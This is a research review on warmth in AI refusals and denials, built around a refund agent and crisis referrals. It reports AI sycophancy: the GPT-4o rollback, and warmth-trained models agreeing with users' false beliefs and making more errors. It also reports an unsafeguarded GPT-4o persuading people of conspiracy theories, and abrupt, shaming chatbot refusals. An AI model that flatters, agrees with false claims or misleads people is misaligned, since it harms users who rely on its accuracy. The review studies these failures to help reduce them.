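People may also believe a false reason, even when the refusal is correct. If the agent refuses to backdate a receipt and says "the system doesn't allow it", the customer may look for an employee whose system does. A false reason can also keep people from discovering that a denial was a mistake. A customer who believes the 30-day limit covers faulty goods has no reason to look for the 90-day rule. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants liked rare refusals better when they came with an invented reason, but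 the experiment did not test whether a warm tone makes such a reason more convincing.

Finally, a kind refusal may make the agent seem careful and honest, and the customer may then believe whatever it says next about the warranty without reading the terms. In a test by Nahar and colleagues, occasional refusals did not make the system seem more accurate, but those refusals were not warm and did not concern anything the participants wanted for themselves.

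None of the experiments on warmth and reliance described here included a refusal, so they tested none of the three possibilities. Their results on answers suggest that warmth might make people slightly more willing to accept refusals, whether correct or not. That is a reasonable starting guess for research, but it is too weak a basis for telling developers to avoid sympathy.

Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice can also do different amounts of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues consider overreliance the greater danger for health workers, because a worker who rejects good advice can fall back on her training and colleagues. Overreliance is usually worse for refunds too, since a customer who accepts a mistaken denial loses the money, while one who disputes a correct denial only wastes some time. For a safety refusal, disbelief can do more harm. If an agent rightly declines to explain how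 to mix two cleaning products, a user who doesn't believe it may try the mixture anyway. Calibrated reliance gives both mistakes equal weight, so researchers should report the two acceptance rates as well as the difference between them.

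## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

Several of the experiments on reliance varied a chatbot's tone but kept its answers the same. Training or instructing a model to be kind may also change its answers. A refund agent made kinder in this way could be wrong about the 30-day limit more often, and reading its messages more carefully would not help customers.

### What developers ask for

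OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, used to prescribe a tone. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style of an earlier version as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the update drops most of the style rules and that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

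In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage criticising any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". He also objects to the update's removal of references to kindness and loving humanity, because he does not see these as matters of style. If he is right, making a model more or less kind may change more than its wording.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for tact but forbids even white lies. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts giving deliberately vague answers to placate people as a breach of honesty. In one example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects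 how much they cared.

When Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so, though it doesn't have to give its reasons. By default, it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, even if the business deploying it has asked otherwise. Under the constitution, it is a fault to provide "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". This rules out partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues tested it, although their participants preferred it to every other kind of refusal. If a request is almost always innocent but occasionally dangerous, Claude can decline without judgement and acknowledge that this user probably means no harm.

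These rules would allow the shop's warm explicit message but not its warm vague one. The case is harder if the shop tells the agent not to mention the maker's warranty. Anthropic lets businesses keep some information from users for commercial reasons, but not in ways that damage the users' interests. A free repair is probably worth enough to the customer that not mentioning the warranty would count as damage, though the model would have to judge that itself.

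Models don't always follow such documents. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The risk of a model that is too agreeable became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called its replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), and the next day it began restoring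 the previous version.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training reward added in the update, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Training on satisfaction had caused roughly the harm that the ratings of refusals would lead us to expect. The episode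 is weaker evidence about warmth, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

Users may fail to report sycophantic advice because they like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people on advice about conflicts with others. Participants who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them. These effects persisted when the researchers accounted for the style of the replies, which suggests that the harm came from the agreement and not from a friendly tone. An agent can in principle be kind to a customer while disagreeing with them. Ibrahim and colleagues directly tested whether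 training for kindness also produces agreement.

### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, drawing equally from six categories, including factual questions, advice and refusals. The conversations contained 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make every reply warmer while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The rewrites expressed more empathy, validated the user's feelings more, and used informal, inclusive language.

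The researchers used the rewrites to fine-tune (further train) five finished models: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. To confirm that this had made the models warmer, they used human ratings and a score based on whether a text seems more likely to follow "My friend said" or "The stranger said". The models became much warmer in the first two passes through the examples and little warmer after that, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

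Both versions then answered four sets of questions. The warm models had higher error rates on every set, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so these are large increases. On average, a task's error rate rose by 60% relative to the original model's.

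The researchers also expanded the questions with sentences in which the user mentioned a feeling, described their relationship with the model or stated a false belief. An illustration in the paper shows a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
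|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A disappointed customer could easily write the kind of message that produced the most errors, such as "I'm really upset about this, and I'm sure your limit is 60 days." If a warm agent agreed, it would promise a refund that the shop won't pay. Agreement could also hurt a customer who asks for too little. If the shop allows 90 days for faulty goods and the customer writes "I suppose I'm too late", a sycophantic agent would confirm the mistake and the customer would miss out on the refund.

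The increase in error rates is larger in the paper's abstract, at 10 to 30 points. The averages in the main text range only from 4.9 to 12.1, and the article includes no calculation for the higher range. That range may describe particular models in particular conditions, since some models did much worse than average. For a developer estimating the effect of this kind of training, 7 points on ordinary questions and about 12 with upset or mistaken users are better figures.

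### Is warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the drop in accuracy, including a general loss of ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only these tests would have noticed almost nothing wrong. The exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

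Reply length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter replies were more often wrong. But each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character gap accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found an increase of 7.0 points.

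For the most informative control, the researchers rewrote the same replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned three of the models on these cold versions. Compared with the originals, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 percentage points lower. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This is good evidence that the style of the examples affected accuracy. The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o, because its cold training was unstable and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate, which makes each example change the model less.

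The cold control doesn't rule out the possibility that the shared conversations reduce accuracy whatever the tone, since they differ from the data that developers originally trained these models on. The cold models learned from the same conversations and still did well, which counts against this, but their concise, direct examples may have improved accuracy and so hidden a loss caused by the data. A model trained on the same replies with no change of tone would show how much of the warm model's loss comes from the data and how much from the warm rewriting. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) adds this control, studies warmth from prompts and reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, and argues that empathy has been blamed too much for the loss of accuracy.

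Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt to tell three of the models to be warm. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than with fine-tuning and not for every model and task. The largest drops came when users stated false beliefs, at up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama. Many businesses set an agent's tone with a system prompt, so these results are probably a better guide to the shop's agent than the fine-tuning results.

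The quality of the rewrites is also uncertain. The researchers checked a sample of 50 against the originals, just over 1% of them. If GPT-4o sometimes dropped a qualification to make a reply friendlier, the models would have learned to leave out qualifications as well as to be warm. That would be a flaw in this training data, but a developer who produced data the same way would have the same problem.

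All five models are also old now. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and large AI companies use more elaborate training than a single round of fine-tuning. Messages that combine a personal disclosure with a factual question may also be rare in practice. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that developers of companion apps may train on far more emotional conversations than these, which could make the effect worse.

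### Why refusals held up

The warm models refused about as often as the originals did on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that models are supposed to turn down. This may be the paper's most reassuring result for an agent that has to say no, because it shows that a model can become warmer and less accurate without becoming easier to talk into causing harm.

The training data probably helped the models keep refusing. Ibrahim and colleagues made refusals one of its six categories to preserve this behaviour, so about a sixth of the conversations gave them practice at declining warmly. The models had no comparable practice at warmly correcting a false belief.

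The two tasks also differ in how close the model is to making a mistake. Developers train models hard to refuse plainly harmful requests, so a small push towards pleasing the user may not change the outcome. On a difficult medical question, the model may only slightly prefer the right answer, and the same push could lead it to give a wrong one. If so, warm models should make more mistakes on borderline requests than on plainly harmful ones. Researchers could test this by taking requests that models only just refuse and rewriting them to come from a sad or pleading user.

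*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to take that prediction seriously, because ordinary training for warmth weakened models' safety in its experiments. The paper suggests an explanation based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. Suppose one direction corresponds to warmth and another to complying with unsafe requests, with an angle θ between them. Training that moves the model a distance *d* towards warmth also moves it *d* cos θ towards compliance. If cos θ is 0.5, a shift of 2 units towards warmth brings a shift of 1 unit towards compliance, and if the directions are at right angles it brings none.

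This account fits the idea of a safety margin, since a model gives in only when the shift carries it past some threshold. It doesn't explain everything, because ordinary warmth training brought the two directions closer to right angles than in the original models, which on its own should have made warmth safer. The shift towards warmth would have to be large enough to outweigh that. The difference from the results of Ibrahim and colleagues may also be due to the training examples, if other warmth data contained fewer refusals.

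Steady refusal rates don't show that the refusals were accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals when they scored accuracy, except on conspiracy theories, where they counted a refusal as correct. A warm agent might therefore refuse to backdate a receipt as reliably as a cold one but give a wrong reason or misstate the warranty terms.

Warmth training seems more likely to cause errors in denials than in refusals. To deny a refund correctly, the agent has to get the date, the rule and any exceptions right, often while an unhappy customer insists on something else. That is much closer to the questions with sad users and false beliefs than to a request for help with a crime.

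### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues leave open the possibility that some ways of making a model warm don't reduce its accuracy. They suggest rewarding models for both warmth and accuracy, or training them on examples of people, such as skilled therapists, disagreeing kindly. Their data came from ordinary chatbot replies, which may contain few such examples.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* trains models with a persona that is low in agreeableness, meaning less inclined to go along with people. The trained models were warmer and safer than the originals, but their scores on a standard knowledge test fell modestly. The method therefore seems to have protected safety better than accuracy.

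Careful instructions may achieve a lot without any training. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, compared three system prompts on four recent models. The first was a baseline. The second, a factual prompt, combined a neutral tone with rules for holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions. The third kept those rules but asked the model to show warmth in proportion to the situation and acknowledge what the user had disclosed.

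| Model | Sycophancy with the baseline prompt | Sycophancy with the warm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The warm prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in every model, and the models failed to acknowledge users' feelings and circumstances appropriately in at most 2 of 110 samples. The factual prompt cut sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed to acknowledge users' feelings and circumstances appropriately in 8% to 42% of samples.

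These results support both sides of the argument. A model can be much warmer than a strictly factual one and still far less sycophantic than it would be by default. But the warm and factual prompts shared the same rules for standing firm, so the gap of 5 to 18 points between them is a rough estimate of how much sycophancy the warmth added. The gap doesn't measure factual errors, and the researchers wrote the warm prompt to do well on both of their measures. A shop would need to check that similar instructions work on its own customers' messages.

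*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that models trained not to give way to users may also fail to revise their answers when they should. A customer who writes "your returns page allows 90 days for faulty goods" may be mistaken or may have found a rule that the agent missed. An agent that has only learned to hold its position would deny the refund either way, so a developer should test it with both upset customers who are right and upset customers who are wrong. In both cases, the agent should look up the rule before it answers.

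## Does warmth make people accept a no and take the safer option?

A shop might accept a few extra mistakes if a kinder agent got more customers to drop hopeless claims and send in the warranty form. Research on fair treatment at work gives some reason to expect that it would, since it suggests that people accept an unwelcome outcome more readily when they get adequate reasons and respectful treatment. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argued in *An integrative framework* that researchers cannot study the effect of an outcome separately from the procedure behind it. Fair treatment seems to matter most when the outcome is bad, perhaps because people who get what they wanted have little reason to question the decision.

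This account is only partly about warmth, since reasons are part of a message's substance. An experiment has to vary reasons and respect separately to show whether warmth adds anything.

Greenberg (1994), in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, tested how 732 clerical workers responded to different announcements of a smoking ban at their workplace. The announcements varied in how thoroughly they explained the need for the ban and how much sensitivity they showed about its effect on the workers. In questionnaires completed immediately afterwards, workers were more accepting of the ban when the announcement was either thorough or sensitive, and most accepting when it was both. Heavy smokers, who had the most to lose, accepted the ban least.

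This supports adding sympathy to a clear denial, because sensitivity helped even alongside a thorough explanation. But all the announcements stated the ban, so none resembled the shop's vague messages. The ban also applied to everyone, while a denial rejects one customer's claim. And workers who say on a questionnaire that they accept a ban may still break it.

Rodell and Colquitt (2009) studied another real smoking ban, using ratings from people close to the employees as well as the employees' own reports. Employees who felt they were treated with respect tended to support the ban more, according to those ratings. This was a correlation, so employees who already liked the ban may have remembered their treatment more kindly.

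Respect may work by changing what people think of the speaker. Leung, Su and Morris found in two studies (*When is criticism not constructive?*) that employees accepted criticism more readily when a supervisor delivered it fairly. Fair treatment made them less likely to blame the criticism on the supervisor's character, which made them more willing to accept it. If kindness does the same for a refusal, customers who read the warm message should be less likely to think the shop is cheating them.

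Fair treatment can also make a bad outcome hurt more. *High procedural fairness* (2002) reports that a fair procedure made people's view of themselves depend more on the outcome. An applicant who loses a job to the boss's nephew can blame the boss, but one who is rejected through a fair process may conclude that they weren't good enough. This is a bigger concern for an agent that delivers job or loan rejections than for one that refuses late refund claims, which gives customers little reason to doubt their worth.

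### When the speaker is a machine

If kindness helps by convincing people that the speaker has no bad intentions, it may help less when the speaker is an AI. *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human!* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared reactions to offers from AI and human agents. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably if it came from a human. The researchers think people see weaker personal intentions behind an AI's offer, so they neither resent the AI for a bad offer nor give it much credit for a good one.

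A plain AI may therefore have an advantage in delivering bad news. The same research found that people saw stronger intentions in an AI when it was made more humanlike. A warm message could have the same effect, and a customer who had seen the denial as the output of a rule might start to wonder about the agent's motives. This is a guess, because the experiments compared types of speaker, not warm and plain wordings of the same refusal.

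Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in *Blame the Bot*, which combined a telecommunications company's records with four experiments. Customers who were already angry were less satisfied with a humanlike chatbot than with a plainer one, thought less of the company, and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not show this pattern. The researchers concluded that a humanlike chatbot raises expectations of what it can do, and that angry customers react badly when it falls short.

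Humanlike features and warmth often occur together, but an agent can express regret without a human name or face. A refund agent could say "I'm sorry, I know you hoped for your money back" and still obviously be a machine. The result is another reason not to promise or imply help that the agent can't provide, and it fits the University of South Florida's finding that customers disliked chatbots that mirrored their frustration.

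### Confrontation and empathy in counselling

Counsellors for problem drinkers also try to get people to take a safer course they may not want. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor listens with empathy and draws out the client's own reasons for changing, instead of arguing. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* traces this style to a surprising result from a study of nine counsellors. Supervisors ranked the counsellors by empathy, and their rankings accounted for about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. But nine counsellors is a very small sample, and the most empathic may also have been the most skilful in other ways.

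Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with an empathic counsellor, or a waiting list. Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks of the check-up and stayed down for a year. Clients resisted the confrontational style significantly more, and those who resisted more did worse a year later.

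However, the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. The experiment was small, with about 14 people per group if the groups were equal, so it could have missed even a large difference. The study's better-known result is that clients drank more a year later the more their counsellor had confronted them (r = .65). Counsellors may have confronted the most stubborn drinkers most, so this correlation doesn't show that confrontation caused the drinking.

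Later research only partly supports the idea that empathy produces the change. In *The long view of meta-analysis*, Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017) set out to test two explanations of how motivational interviewing works, using 36 studies. The technical explanation is that particular methods lead clients to voice reasons for change. The relational explanation is that the counsellor's empathy and general attitude produce the change. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises a meta-analysis that found support for the technical explanation but none for the relational one. Clients spoke against change more when counsellors advised, confronted or directed them.

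Motivational interviewing as a whole can still help. *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach* cites a Cochrane review in which the method reduced drinking and did at least as well as the treatments it was compared with. The results are less certain for people experiencing homelessness. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* combined three studies of this group, in which motivational interviewing reduced substance use by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range just included no effect.

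For an AI agent, this evidence is stronger against confrontation than for sympathy. The shop's cold message is plain and not argumentative, so it differs from confrontational counselling. The typical refusal that Li and colleagues found is much closer to that counselling, because it gives a moral reason and often expresses disapproval. An agent could remove the disapproval without adding warmth. It could also leave the choice with the customer by asking "Would you like me to fill in the warranty claim?" instead of telling them what to do.

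### What happens when an AI drops the rapport

The best test of warmth in AI persuasion comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In earlier work, arguing with a chatbot made many people less sure of a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbots were polite and often began by sympathising with the person's suspicions. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed parts of the conversation one at a time to find out which mattered.

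Their first study had 1,290 participants in the United States. Each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, and then rated their belief again. The researchers varied the AI's instructions between groups and later had another model rate the AI's first messages for rapport, use of evidence and other features. The table shows four of the groups. It gives differences in evidence and rapport from the standard version in standard deviations.

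| What the researchers told the AI to do | Use of facts and evidence | Rapport | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade the person (standard version) | – | – | 10.9 points |
| Inform the person without trying to persuade | About the same | 1.42 lower | 11.6 points |
| Persuade as briefly as possible | 0.35 lower | 1.12 lower | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 1.90 lower | About the same | 3.8 points |

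Belief fell about as much when the AI built far less rapport. When it kept the rapport but gave no evidence, the drop was about two thirds smaller. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. The warm, vague refund message may have the same weakness, because it offers sympathy in place of a decision and a reason.

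A further analysis compared conversations by how much they used each approach. An increase of one standard deviation in facts and evidence went with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, while the same increase in rapport went with almost no change (between 2.2 points less and 1.9 points more). Because the researchers did not assign these differences at random, this analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of groups.

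The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from warmth. Each comparison in the table could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so, which is more than half of the standard effect. The AI also dropped rapport as a side effect of being told to inform people instead of persuading them, so its rapport and its goal changed together. Participants in all four groups also read beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which may have reassured them even when the AI offered no sympathy.

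An AI can lack rapport without being rude. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand said politeness did not seem to be the key but guessed the chatbot would do worse if it were "outright rude". Making the tone warmer may not do much either. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a related experiment in which a more humanlike tone had no measurable effect on belief.

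Facts are less persuasive in a refusal than in these conversations. Someone who believes that the moon landing was faked can learn a lot in three rounds of conversation. The customer with the broken headphones needs only two numbers, 47 and 30, and may accept both but still think the rule is unfair. More evidence won't help with that objection, but kindness might. Greenberg's workers also faced a rule they could not change, so they are a better guide here than people discussing conspiracy theories.

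### From belief to action

Taking up the safer option is an action, and what changes people's beliefs may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. The conversations worked across two studies with 14,779 people, and in the second they raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

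The second study also compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to improve their opinion of the petition, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people form a specific plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A strategy's effect on opinions was not clearly related to its effect on signing, but with only eight strategies, the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

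This limits what we can learn about uptake from the conspiracy experiments. Facts may persuade a customer that the refund is impossible but not get them to fill in a form. However, none of the eight strategies was simple kindness, so the study does not show that warmth would work when information does not. The participants were also paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort.

The conversations mainly got people to act when they already supported the cause. Similarly, a customer who wants working headphones already wants what the warranty offers. The agent may therefore get more customers to use the warranty by opening the form and filling in the purchase date than by adding sympathy or further explanation.

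En-Hsien Su (2026) studied safety advice in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*. The 227 participants read about Anna, who asks a chatbot what to do about a Google security alert or about wearing a mask on the bus. The risk was high in some versions, such as when criminals already had Anna's login details, and low in others. The chatbot replied in either a precise or a supportive style, and participants said how likely they would be to follow its advice in Anna's place.

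Supportive wording raised emotional trust, the sense that the chatbot cared and would listen, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But trust in the chatbot's competence was a much better predictor of whether people intended to follow its advice. Emotional trust predicted this only when the risk was low. Trust in the chatbot's competence was slightly lower with supportive wording, although that difference could be due to chance.

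These results suggest that a user who asks about mixing two cleaning products needs to believe that the agent is competent. The evidence is only suggestive because participants had no real account to protect. They also rated their trust and their intention to follow the advice in the same survey, so someone already inclined to follow it may have rated the chatbot as competent for that reason.

The comparison between styles is even weaker. Participants rated the supportive replies only slightly higher for supportiveness than the precise ones (5.69 against 5.36 out of 7), and the difference just missed statistical significance. The supportive reply about the security alert was also more than four times as long, asking Anna several questions before giving any advice and then offering a more personal plan. A reader in a hurry to secure an account might find this less competent, whatever its tone.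 Su recommends that later studies vary supportiveness and precision separately, since a reply can have both.

The studies of AI refusals described earlier asked people what they thought of a reply, so they can't show what users do next. A refused user might accept the answer, rephrase the request, argue, ask for a human, or leave and try another model. Developers could count these responses in their records, but some are hard to interpret. A user who rephrases may be explaining a harmless purpose or trying to get around a safety rule, and a user who leaves may have accepted the refusal or gone to find the dangerous instructions elsewhere. For the refund agent, the clearest sign of success is a warranty claim that the manufacturer receives.

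### Is it manipulation?

If warmth gets more customers to accept a denial, it may do so without giving them any new reason to think the denial is right, which sounds like manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) warns that building trust and rapport carries an inherent risk of harm from the process of persuasion itself, because AI systems have no emotions and cannot form bonds with people. Simulated empathy is one of its examples. On this view, an agent could wrong a customer even if it steers them to a free repair.

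One reply is that no wording is neutral, since a curt denial can also sway customers without giving them a reason, by making them too angry to notice the warranty. If a kind sentence calms someone enough to weigh the choice properly, it helps their reasoning instead of bypassing it. This defence covers the warm explicit message but not the warm vague one, because it depends on the customer having the facts.

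It also matters whether the agent's warmth benefits the customer or the shop. Encouraging a customer to use the warranty gets them a working pair of headphones, while soothing them into dropping a claim lets the shop keep the money. Garvey and colleagues raised a similar concern about companies using AI to overcome customers' resistance to poor offers. A shop that measured its agent's kindness by how many complaints it prevented would wrongly reward it for soothing customers into dropping claims.

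One partial test is to tell people about the technique in advance. If it then stops working, it probably depended on their not noticing it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told one group beforehand that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not clearly less than the 10.9-point fall in the standard version. Researchers could test warmth the same way by telling some customers that the shop has instructed its agent to sound sympathetic. If warmth no longer made those customers more likely to accept a denial, the sympathy would look like a trick. If it still did, the objection would be somewhat weaker, though people can also knowingly respond to flattery.

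### Would it work for a wrong refusal?

Warmth would probably make people more likely to accept a wrong refusal too, since a kind sentence reads the same whether the refusal is right or wrong. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, warmth raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Greenberg's workers might have accepted a pointless ban just as readily if the announcement had been equally sensitive.

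Reasons can mislead people too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants also thought the AI promoting the theory was more collaborative and made better arguments than the one arguing against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

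Invented evidence therefore persuaded people about as well as real evidence, and people preferred the AI that misled them. The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, which made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Unlike a rule about kindness, a rule that an agent must give true reasons can favour correct answers, because often no true reason supports a mistaken denial.

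Honest mistakes are harder to prevent. An agent that has misread the returns policy will wrongly give the 30-day limit as its reason, and telling it to be accurate won't correct the misreading. A link to the rule would let the customer check, and a later correction can also help. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told misled participants about the deception and had an AI rebut the false claims, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended up lower than before the first conversation. The researchers knew which participants they had misled, but a shop would have to audit its denials to find the customers it had wrongly turned away.

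## How should an AI hand a distressed person over to human help?

A customer who writes that they can't pay the rent and don't see how to go on needs more than help with a warranty claim. General chatbots get many such messages. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

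When someone who has been talking openly mentions wanting to die, a safeguard tends to trigger, and the chatbot declines to go on and gives a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States. This is an escalation, but to a person who wanted to keep talking it is also a refusal. The chatbot may have sounded attentive for an hour before switching to a stock sentence. Someone who already feels like a burden can easily take the switch as proof that they are one, especially if the reply also expresses disapproval, as many refusals about self-harm do.

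### Before, during and after the refusal

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. The paper divides the experience of a refusal into five phases.

| Phase | What some users described | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Coming to see ChatGPT as a friend, then feeling angry when it refused | An explanation of its limits before the conversation gets personal |
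| Encounter | Mentioning that alcohol was now tiring, and being told to see a doctor | A clarifying question first, and a response that fits the level of risk |
| Framing | Feeling shamed by blunt refusals | Wording that puts the limit on the system and not on the person |
| Referral | Feeling patronised by general advice to get professional help | Options that suit the person's location and circumstances |
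| Aftermath | Accepting the refusal later, or moving to another chatbot | A follow-up, and help with reaching a person |

Participants also rated the psychological effect of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the midpoint of 4. Participants rated short-term effects lower (3.49) than long-term ones (4.07). These ratings are weak evidence of harm or benefit. Only 13 users had experienced such a refusal. The written scenarios that participants rated came mostly from news reports and Reddit, where people tend to post bad experiences. Individual ratings also varied so much that the gap between users and professionals could be due to chance.

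The interviews are more informative about wording. Users distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones that steer the conversation elsewhere. One woman said soft refusals can feel gentler to newcomers, but she had come to see them as "camouflaged". She preferred hard refusals because she could tell when something she said had triggered one. This is only one user's opinion, but it is a first-hand account of gentle wording making a refusal harder to recognise.

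She also liked a message from Replika, a companion app: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This wording puts the fault with the system, not the user. But it is honest only if the system really is learning, so it would be misleading if the developer had decided that the system should never discuss the topic.

How people reacted to a referral depended on whether they could use it. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later decided it had been right, noting that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Kinder wording would not solve the problem for users who had turned to AI because they distrusted professional care or could not get it, since the chatbot was sending them back to something they had already ruled out. One feared that calling 988 would bring the police to the door.

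The professionals generally still favoured referral, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's reply. But one said that being given only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and suggested asking the person which of two services they would be more likely to use.

### A proposal for a gentler ending

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the harm from a sudden ending "abrupt refusal secondary harm", "secondary" because it comes from the safeguard and not from the person's original trouble. They compare this to therapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment. Chatbot users can also form attachments and disclose painful things, so Ni and Yang argue that a sudden refusal may leave them ashamed or isolated and less willing to seek help again.

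Their remedy, the "compassionate completion standard", replaces the sudden refusal with a series of steps. The AI explains its limits before any crisis arises. When it detects risk, it slows the conversation, acknowledges the person's feelings, says that a safety rule may apply, and offers two to four safe options. It then takes responsibility for the limit ("These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you"), helps the person plan what to say to a helper, and checks that the plan suits the person.

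Ni and Yang propose this as a concept and present no trial of it. They say researchers still need to separate the harm caused by how an AI refuses from the distress the person already felt. They also want trials to check whether the compassionate steps prolong dangerous conversations.

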